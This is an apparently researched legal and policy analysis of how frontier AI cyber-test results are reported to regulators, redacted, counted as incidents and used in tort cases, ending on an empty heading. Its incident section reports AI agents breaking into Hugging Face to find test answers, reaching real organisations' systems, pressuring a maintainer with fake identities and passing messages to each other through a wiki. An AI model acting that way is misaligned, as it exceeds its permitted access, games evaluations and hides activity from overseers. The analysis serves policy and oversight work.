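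Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research can also publicly explain the limits of its work.

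OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If an evaluator under these terms found that an internal model completed the network attack in 4 of 10 runs, the committee would learn of the result, but the evaluator could not publish it.

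Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. After Gyges wrote this in September, METR published its disagreement with Anthropic, which is some evidence that the evaluators can be critical despite those ties. The point about authority still holds, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors for findings it dislikes.

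### The invented result from different testers

The table shows how the weight of the 4 of 10 result depends on who produced it.

| Who reports 4 of 10 | What a regulator still has to trust | Possible legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | That it disclosed every set of runs and graded them properly | Triggers whatever the company's framework promises; may belong in its reports to regulators or the public |
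| An external evaluator chosen by the developer | That the developer supplied the right version and enough time | Supports a signatory's case under the EU code |
| An embedded evaluator | That any redacted evidence supports the conclusion | None of its own |
| An Illinois auditor, from 2028 | That the developer's test was sound, since the auditor need not repeat it | Helps to show whether the developer followed its framework |
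| The UK institute or CAISI | That the agreed access was enough | None of its own |
| The Commission or its appointed expert | That its testers were competent | Can support interim measures or a fine if there is also a breach |

The tester's authority matters most when two results conflict. Suppose the developer reports 0 of 10 with safeguards on, and experts appointed by the Commission then get 5 of 10. The difference is unlikely to be luck (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.03). The experts may have tried harder to get past the safeguards, or the developer may have tested carelessly. If the developer had signed the EU code, it would have to explain why it had underestimated what attackers could achieve, and the Commission could demand stronger protections. If CAISI had got the same result, it could warn the developer, but no federal law would stop the developer from releasing the model unchanged.

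## What must be disclosed and to whom

Regulators and the public usually learn about a result like 4 of 10 from a document the developer wrote. In the US states, that document is the public transparency report, while under the EU code it is the longer, confidential model report. A company that sells in both markets therefore writes two accounts of the same model, and the readers of one may never see the other.

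### The two reports

| | Transparency report (state laws) | Model report (EU code) |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Anyone, on the company's website | The AI Office |
| Due | Before or at release | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts the company's good faith |
| Test results | A summary | All results relevant to systemic risk |
| Possible redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and anything another law protects | Only what national security law requires |
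| Full text | The company keeps redacted material for five years | The AI Office has it; the company keeps supporting records for at least ten years |
| Updates | For each substantially modified version | When the case for release weakens materially, and normally every six months for the company's most capable models |

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. Developers can put these summaries in the system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model. The law does not specify how detailed a summary must be. The Illinois General Assembly added a requirement that summaries be machine-readable, which will help researchers collect them.

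The model report must contain much more. Samwald and colleagues require it to describe the tasks, grading and elicitation, and to compare scores across model versions and test settings. If a run shaped the company's view of a risk, the company must include the log of that run as well as the random samples. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the remaining risk would no longer hold. Smaller companies may give less detail.

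Some of this evidence can arrive after release. A company that uses the 15-day extension must send an interim report without delay that justifies going ahead and describes any material changes to the wider risk landscape. This report need not include the full evaluation record, so customers could be using the invented model for three weeks before officials saw the logs behind the 4 of 10 result.

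The EU code requires a public summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. It requires none for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". Europeans may therefore learn more from a company's California report than from anything it publishes under the code.

### Redactions and vague summaries

A company that redacts its transparency report must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It does not have to send the unredacted version to any state office. In Illinois, auditors will see that version, but the company can redact the audit report before giving the state a copy.

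The AI Office normally receives everything, but the national security exception could matter for American companies. If a model had a score on the classified US cyber benchmark, its developer would probably have to leave that score out of the model report.

A company can hide more with a vague summary than with a redaction. If it writes that its model "showed some ability to attack simulated networks", the reader learns neither the score nor the number of runs, and the company has no redaction to explain because it removed nothing from the document.

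According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an earlier version of New York's law would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. The final version dropped this rule, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* notes that New York's new AI office can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", a power that California's law does not give its regulator.

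### Summaries of risks from internal use

The internal-use summaries that large developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, are confidential. Only staff with a specific need to know may read them, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. The legislature said that releasing such information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The office will publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, but the law does not require it to publish anything about the summaries, even in aggregate.

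New York's rules differ in two small ways. The state's office must agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one, and it may share the summaries with other government bodies. California's law expressly allows officials to share incident reports and reports from employees, but that provision does not mention internal-use summaries. A federal agency might therefore receive a summary from New York that California officials would hesitate to share. New York's exemption from records requests also cites the wrong section of the law for these summaries, apparently by mistake, which could give someone requesting them an argument for access.

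### False statements and omissions

All three state laws prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. There is an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A company that reported 0 of 10 because of a hidden grading bug would probably be protected if it had checked the logs with ordinary care, but perhaps not if it had ignored warnings from its own engineers.

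The ban also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clauses in California and New York mention only large ones. New York matches California's maximum of $1 million for a first violation and allows up to $3 million for later ones.

True statements can also mislead by omission. If the invented developer published the 0 of 10 result and left out the 4 of 10, a reader might conclude that the model lacked the skill to carry out the attack. The state could argue that the omission made the statement misleading, or that the company had failed to summarise its results. The EU rule on omissions is more direct, because Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a company that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

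### A public system card from 2026

Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while Mythos 5 was at first available only to selected partners. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, describes the card as long but lists the architecture, parameter count, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

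Under the EU code, Anthropic's model report must give at least a high-level description of the architecture, training method and data, and explain how they differ from those of its other models. It must also describe how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. The code does not specifically require the parameter count in this report.

These gaps affect how an outsider can interpret a score. If a new model is much better at hacking than the last one, the cause might be more computing power or a new training technique. A new technique might soon improve other models as well. The AI Office should receive enough information to consider this, but the public may have to guess what caused the improvement.

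An outsider also cannot tell whether the public card includes every important result. Two days after publication, Anthropic amended the card to correct several errors and to note that CAIS, an outside research group, had contributed to one evaluation. Readers can follow such corrections in the changelog, but they cannot use it to find a test that the company never mentioned. The card for the next version runs to more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, but even a card that long could still omit important results. To check a card for omissions, someone would need to compare it with the confidential report.

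### What silence means

The absence of a published alarming result for a model is more reassuring when companies disclose most of the alarming results they have. Suppose 20 of every 100 models have one. If companies disclose 95% of these results, 19 become public, and 1 of the remaining 81 models (about 1%) has an undisclosed alarming result. If companies disclose only 30%, 6 become public, and 14 of the remaining 94 models (about 15%) have one.

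In general, if $p$ is the share of models with an alarming result and $d$ is the share of those results that companies disclose, then

$$P(\text{alarming} \mid \text{none disclosed}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.2$, this gives $0.01/0.81 \approx 1.2\%$ for $d = 0.95$ and $0.14/0.94 \approx 14.9\%$ for $d = 0.3$. The calculation assumes that the 20% figure is right, that no company falsely announces an alarming result, and that the reader knows nothing else about the model.

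The disclosure rate is the hardest number to estimate, because outsiders only see the results that companies disclose. Six public alarms among 100 models could mean that only six models had one and companies disclosed them all, or that 20 did and companies hid most of them. Companies do sometimes publish bad news. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) prominently announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. But counting such announcements does not show how many other alarms companies withheld.

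A company may also have no alarming result to disclose because it never ran the test. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, but companies test only half of those 20. Even if they disclose 95% of the alarming results, about 12% of the models with no disclosed alarming result are dangerous. Here, more testing would help much more than a higher disclosure rate.

It also matters whether a company has published a clean result or no result at all. Suppose 80 of 100 models have clean results and 20 have alarming ones, and companies publish 90% of the clean results and 30% of the alarming ones. That leaves 8 clean and 14 alarming results unpublished, so a model with no published result has about a 64% chance of having an alarming one. Readers have more reason to be suspicious of a missing result when companies publish most of their clean ones.

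Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a caution to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The absence of a reported alarming result can therefore mean different things to different readers. The AI Office is entitled to all relevant results from signatories, while the public depends on summaries. If alarming results reached the AI Office 95% of the time and the public 30% of the time, an official who saw none would put the chance that one existed at about 1%, and a journalist would put it at about 15%. Silence from smaller frontier developers is even weaker evidence of safety, because the state laws don't require them to publish test results.

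### Arguments over publication

The best reason for secrecy is that some details are dangerous. Criminals could learn how to carry out a 32-step attack from the log of a successful one, and they could use a list of ways past a model's safeguards until the company fixes the weaknesses. This danger justifies withholding the log much more than a bare score of 4 of 10, which gives an attacker very little help.

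Trade secret claims are harder for outsiders to judge. A detailed account of how testers drew out a model's abilities might help a competitor train its own model. But a company might also call an embarrassing detail a trade secret, and the public can't see what was redacted. Under a bill in the New York State Senate, an outside verifier would check each year whether a large developer's redactions complied with the law. This would make trade secret claims harder to abuse without making the secrets public.

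Companies may also be more candid with a regulator than with the public, particularly if someone could later use a published admission against them in court. They still have some reason to be guarded, since the AI Office can itself seek fines. Confidentiality also leaves a small office to find mistakes that hundreds of outside researchers might otherwise look for.

Supporters of publication want outsiders to be able to check companies' claims. California's legislature argued in its findings that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, with companies disclosing what they know and government bodies verifying it. But a short summary gives outsiders little to check. For example, a published average would not have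 revealed the misnamed file that spoiled some runs in the third joint testing exercise.

Publication should also make models easier to compare. Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, based on research from 2024, argued that common documentation requirements would help people compare models from different countries. Published scores can lead to bad comparisons because companies use different tests and protocols, but readers can spot these more easily if companies publish the test conditions too. A sensible compromise would be for companies to publish the score, the number of runs and the main conditions, and to give the logs only to regulators and auditors. Neither the state laws nor the EU code clearly requires this.

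### The invented result in both reports

Suppose the invented developer has signed the EU code, sells its model in California and uses the cyber test in its Californian framework.

| Part of the result | AI Office receives | Public receives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 without safeguards | The score | A summary, possibly without the number |
| 0 of 10 with safeguards | The score, with a comparison of risk with and without safeguards | A summary, possibly without the number |
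| Elicitation and grading | A description | Nothing required |
| Logs | At least five random samples, and more on request | Nothing required |
| Why the company released the model | A detailed justification | A summary of the steps it took under its framework |

Even the random samples depend on how the company organises its report. If it treats the ten runs without safeguards as a separate evaluation and picks five of their logs at random, the chance that none shows a successful attack is about 2%. If it combines all 20 runs into one evaluation and picks five logs from those, the chance is 28%. The AI Office should still receive the log of at least one successful attack under the code's separate rule on especially informative runs.

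In California, the company could comply with a sentence such as "The model sometimes completed a simulated network attack without safeguards, but not with them". This is accurate but omits that the result with safeguards comes from only ten runs. The Office of Emergency Services would have to ask the company for that number, because SB 53 gives the office no express power to demand it.

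## When the test itself becomes a reportable incident

A cyber evaluation is meant to be harmless because the model attacks a simulated target. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the UK AI Security Institute all disclosed tests in which models went on to target real systems or people. Each then had to explain an incident as well as a test result. Laws treat incidents separately from test results, with different definitions and deadlines, so an event that must be reported within five days in the EU may not have to be reported in California.

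### The 2026 incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking ability. The models were looking for the answers to the test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The company's later technical report attributes much of the activity to the prototype.

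Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. In the worst case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the access.

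The UK institute found its own case on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber test across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

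Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that is a poor estimate of how often models behave this way. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent. A law that required a report for each incident would have to specify whether this was one incident, 10 or 19.

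In the German wiki case, OpenAI's agents filled DseWiki, a dormant site for programmers, with thousands of posts between late May and early July and used it to pass messages to one another. According to Willison's timeline, about 13,000 of the edits were made in one week in June. Two outside researchers told Reuters that they found the activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised behaviour by agents. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September.

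Another OpenAI case, from May, involved RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its agents were only trying to get internet access for harmless tasks.

### How an incident changes the score

Suppose that in one of its four successful runs without safeguards, the invented model reached a real company's network and found the flag there. The model did not complete the simulated attack, so that run should not count as a success, and the score drops to 3 of 10.

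The break-in is also better evidence of danger than the success it replaces, because the target was real. OpenAI similarly said the Hugging Face case implied that capabilities measured in the UK institute's tests apply in real-world settings. An official who saw only the corrected score would think the model slightly weaker than before, but the incident report would give them good reason to think it more dangerous.

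### Definitions and deadlines

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
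- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois largely follow this definition but allow less time for reporting. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets fixed deadlines for signatories to meet this requirement.

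| Regime | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
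| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Signatories get twice as long to report a death as a hack. This may be because the 2-, 10- and 15-day limits match those the Act sets for high-risk AI systems, and because it can take time to establish that a model contributed to a death. Signatories cannot wait for proof, though, because they must also report when they reasonably suspect a link.

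OpenAI would have had no trouble meeting these deadlines in the Hugging Face case. The company detected suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July and went public on 21 July. If counted from 20 July, the 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July, the five-day limit on 25 July and the 15-day limit on 4 August.

Detection is a bigger weakness. Reporting deadlines generally run from when a company learns of an incident, so a company that rarely checks its logs may never have to report. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but it found them only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review. OpenAI also concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner. A shorter deadline would not have helped in either case.

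### The same events in the US and the UK

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California considered the Hugging Face case to fall short of SB 53's reporting threshold. This is unsurprising given the law's definition, since nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The rule on deception comes closest to applying, since the models got around OpenAI's controls. But the state would have had to show that they deceived OpenAI, rather than just bypassing its security, and that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception for tests would be less of an obstacle than it first appears, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of its staff.

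The agents at the UK institute did use deception, but against a software maintainer rather than their developer, so the rule doesn't cover that case either. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own breakouts shortly after OpenAI, and none of these cases triggered California's law. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, but their similar definitions would probably have led to the same result.

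Federal lawmakers had to rely on voluntary answers. After the Hugging Face case, two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and the company declined to answer, as Fortune (2026) reports. When the wiki case emerged, the New York legislator Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. The Federal Trade Commission later opened an inquiry under its consumer protection powers, which do not depend on any definition of an AI incident.

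The UK has no AI law that would have required its institute to report, but the institute notified GitHub, the software platform its agents had misused, and then published its findings a week after the discovery. Laws that put the duty to report on developers are awkward when someone else runs the test, because the developer depends on the tester to tell it what happened. In this case, Anthropic and OpenAI made the models, but a government body ran the test, chose to allow internet access and held the logs.

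### Reports to Brussels

European Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of the July incidents before going public, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts could be accurate, since a private briefing to the Commission does not inform Parliament.

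The Hugging Face case fits the code's category for a serious cybersecurity breach, if the law applies at all. The wiki case is much harder to classify. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody stole anything and no one has demonstrated measurable harm, so the code has no obvious deadline for it.

OpenAI nevertheless filed a report about the wiki. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the Commission had received it but would not say when. The date matters because Reuters had found that the company's leadership knew of the activity weeks before the public did. If the 15-day limit applied and OpenAI filed more than 15 days after learning of the activity, the report was late.

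OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems, according to a Commission spokesperson quoted in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but also notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. On the public evidence, the outcome is strange because OpenAI reported the case with no demonstrated harm but not the one that forced a site to close registrations for four days.

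### Whether the AI Act applies to a test

The legal dispute is about the Act's exclusion for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which recounts the interview, also quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. He thinks the drafters never foresaw this kind of problem.

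Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less categorical. Interviewed for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gori described the Act as product legislation, built around the moments when a company places something on the market or puts it into service. A model that attacks a real system but was never for sale does not fit that structure well, and Gori sees no clear consensus on what the AI Office can do about it.

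The Commission and others have offered several replies, which are stronger for some models than for others.

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but a weaker argument that the Act already contains one, because governments regulate dangerous laboratories through laws written for them, while the AI Act expressly excludes most of this testing.

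The official's test also fits some of the cases better than others. OpenAI's models escaped, and the attack affected Hugging Face customers in the EU. Anthropic's models used a connection that people had left open by mistake, which hardly counts as an escape. Anthropic has also not named the three organisations. The UK institute deliberately gave its agents internet access. If an escape were required, the Act would cover a developer whose containment failed but not one that had no containment.

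In another reply, the Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. This works reasonably well for a model that a company eventually sells, because the duties can then extend back to its development, but less well for OpenAI's prototype, which the company never intended to sell and has since deactivated.

The Commission could also treat the test as evidence of a failure instead of regulating the test itself. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, so OpenAI had to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. If the company had badly underestimated what Sol could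 do without safeguards, that failure would concern a product on sale.

This seems to be the Commission's best route, because the exclusion does not cover tests run on a model after its release, and the code generally treats a version without safeguards as the same model. OpenAI's obvious defence would be that the prototype caused most of the damage.

The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. A test that reaches real systems by accident fits that description poorly, though someone might still argue that it counts.

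Maarten Herbosch takes a middle position in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), arguing that the Hugging Face case was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. A purely internal prototype that attacked a company on its own would be the obvious difficult case.

### The Commission's requests and the expected investigations

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, after all of these attacks. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

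On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's attacks. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Bloomberg's sources said the office wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had hit any EU-based organisations. The victims' location would matter a great deal if the Commission relied on effects in the EU market.

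Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or delay them until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Neither the requests nor an investigation would establish that a company had broken the law.

The duties on systemic risk already applied in July 2026, but the Commission's power to impose fines began only on 2 August. The companies could therefore object to fines for earlier conduct. The Commission would avoid that objection if it found a failure that continued after 2 August, or a misleading answer to one of its requests.

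Even a successful investigation might have limited practical effect. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can respond to a market restriction by saying it has shut down the model and now uses another. OpenAI has already done this with its prototype. Pandit would rather regulators specify protective measures, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

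### Harm, model status or timing

Changing one fact at a time in the Hugging Face case helps to separate the reasons for the different outcomes.

| Change | California | New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reportable | Laws not in force | Disputed |
| The loss of control injured someone | Reportable | Laws not in force | Still disputed |
| Both models were on sale | Not reportable | Laws not in force | Much harder to dispute |
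| The attack happened in January 2027 | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Still disputed, but with enforcement powers in place |

In California, the harm requirement determined the outcome. SB 53's definition covers unreleased frontier models, so the prototype's status was not an obstacle. In the EU, the main obstacle is the model's status, while timing affects what the Commission can do about a breach. The wiki case is an exception because its lack of harm matters as much in the EU as in California, so it would be hard to classify there even if every model involved had been on sale.

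### Proposals and changes since

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 but in August asked California to strengthen it. The company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defines these incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

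That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack and at least the worst of Anthropic's three cases. It would probably not cover the wiki, where anyone could post and the agents took nothing confidential. A monitoring duty would also have to come with a duty to report this kind of conduct. Otherwise, California's officials might still learn of it from a company blog.

The company may have mixed motives. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites an expert who thinks the request could also help OpenAI keep its lead, since smaller competitors would find the new safeguards harder to afford. Lawmakers would have reason to examine who would bear the costs, but the gap in the law would still exist. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, objects for a different reason. He thinks the governor should have signed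 his broader bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to throttle or shut down any model that cost at least $100 million to train. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* dates the bill to within days of the Hugging Face disclosure. A shutdown switch is useful only once someone notices a problem, and OpenAI took almost a week after the Hugging Face compromise to detect suspicious activity.

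OpenAI also promised a framework for disclosing what it calls misalignment incidents, in which models behave in ways nobody intended. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company said it had no clear standard to follow for reporting such behaviour when it appears during training, evaluation or deployment. A voluntary standard could cover cases without measurable damage, like the wiki, but the company would still decide which ones qualified.

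The testers have changed their methods too. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious logs, and has promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on outside testing companies. The UK institute is adding finer controls on internet access and monitoring that can block an agent during a run. These changes should make tests safer, but they may make new scores harder to compare with those from before the incidents.

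## What a test result proves in a liability case

People harmed by an AI model may be able to sue its developer for compensation and use the developer's own test results as evidence. Such cases fall under tort law, which covers wrongful acts that injure people or damage their property. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort liability America's current default mechanism for governing frontier AI.

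A tort claimant does not have to show that a model met a compute threshold or caused 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California's reporting rule covered none of the 2026 attacks by AI agents, but OpenAI still faces a lawsuit over attacks by its agents, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

Product tests have helped decide such cases before. Ford's crash tests on the Pinto showed that a collision at about 21 miles per hour could puncture the fuel tank. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld an award to a boy who was severely burned in a Pinto. The tests helped show that Ford knew of the danger, and cost estimates showed that the company could have reduced it for less than $16 a car. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

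### A negligence case in California

Suppose a criminal gets past the safeguards on the invented model and uses it to take over a small clinic's network. Equipment shuts down, injuring a patient, who sues the developer for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. The developer's files contain the cyber result, which was 4 of 10 without safeguards and 0 of 10 with them.

| Issue | The patient's argument | The developer's answer |
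|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | The model had already taken over a weakly defended network in a test | A simulation is not a clinic, and the criminal first had to defeat the safeguards |
| Knowledge | The developer had the 4 of 10 result before release | It also had the 0 of 10 result |
| A safer design | The developer could have used a stricter filter | That filter would have blocked too many ordinary requests |
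| Reasonable care | Ten runs were too few to rely on | Other companies tested no more than this |

Foreseeability depends on how specific the prediction has to be. Nobody could have predicted an attack on this clinic, but the developer could have predicted that somebody would misuse the model against a weakly defended network. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses a similar argument that alignment failures may be foreseeable as a class even when individual failures are not. The paper accepts that foreseeability of this kind helps to establish a duty of care. Foreseeability does not settle how to divide blame among several parties, here the developer, the criminal and perhaps a clinic that neglected its security.

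A developer that saw the 4 of 10 result and released the model with no safeguards would risk punitive damages for consciously disregarding the danger. That accusation would be much harder to prove against a developer that saw the 0 of 10 result.

The most useful evidence that a safer design was feasible may be the developer's own test of a version it decided not to sell. If the developer had tried a stricter filter that stopped every attack, the patient could cite that result. The developer would want to respond with figures on how many harmless requests the filter refused.

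The standard of reasonable care comes from outside the company. Skipping a test that has become good practice can count against a developer, and *Operational Agency* (2026) makes this argument about red-teaming. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) says that industry standards are emerging for red-teaming, risk analysis and outside audits, and that following them could help a developer's defence. But American courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless, so matching competitors is not a complete defence.

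A well-known formula, though a debated one, treats it as negligent to skip a precaution when

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm it would prevent and $L$ the size of that harm. Suppose an outside team would have charged $200,000 to attack the safeguards, and its work would have cut the chance of a $10 million injury by 4 percentage points. The check was worth $400,000, so skipping it looks careless. This reasoning could apply to both Company A and Company B, the hypothetical developers that skipped such a check. Company B complied with SB 53, but it could still lose a negligence case.

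### What the range cannot prove about the clinic

The patient must also prove that the model caused the injury. The cyber result shows that the model could have carried out such an attack, but the patient needs evidence that it did, such as the criminal's account logs. The developer might then argue that the criminal would have succeeded anyway with another company's model. An uplift study would give more direct evidence on this point than the cyber range test.

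The developer could also argue that the criminal's jailbreak broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, since developers with weak safeguards could otherwise use it to escape liability. If red-teaming records showed that testers had once defeated the safeguards by rewording a request, the developer could hardly call the same trick sophisticated.

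The clinic might recover nothing for its own lost business, even if the patient wins, because California generally does not allow negligence claims for purely financial loss.

### The AI cases so far

Courts have given little guidance on dangerous-capability tests. The closest cases concern harm to users, and most of the rulings came early in the litigation. In *Nazario v. ByteDance*, a New York trial court let negligence and product liability claims about the design of an algorithm go ahead (*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, 2026). In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let similar claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead. Neither ruling established that the product was defective.

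In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week. In such a case, not running a test can matter as much as getting a bad result.

### Discovery and privilege

In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery. According to *Operational Agency*, the documents claimants can obtain include risk assessments and safety logs. The paper compares logs from AI systems to the internal safety documents that courts have long admitted as evidence in product cases.

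Discovery could therefore reveal what a short transparency report leaves out. The patient's lawyers might find that the developer ran the test three times and published only the set of runs with no successes, or that an engineer had warned that ten runs were too few. Reporting to regulators in confidence would not necessarily protect the developer, because a rule that stops the public from getting the state's copy does not obviously stop a court from ordering the company to produce its own.

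Some documents are privileged, meaning the other side can't demand them. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so an engineer can't make a test result secret by emailing it to a lawyer. A separate rule protects material prepared because of expected litigation, which might include tests that lawyers order after the attack on the clinic, but probably not a routine test before release.

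Even tests ordered by lawyers are not always protected from disclosure. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach at the bank. Lawyers had directed the work, but the court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway for business reasons. An AI developer that investigates every serious incident under its own framework could face the same argument. Sharing a privileged report with an outside evaluator can also end the privilege.

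### Improvements made after the harm

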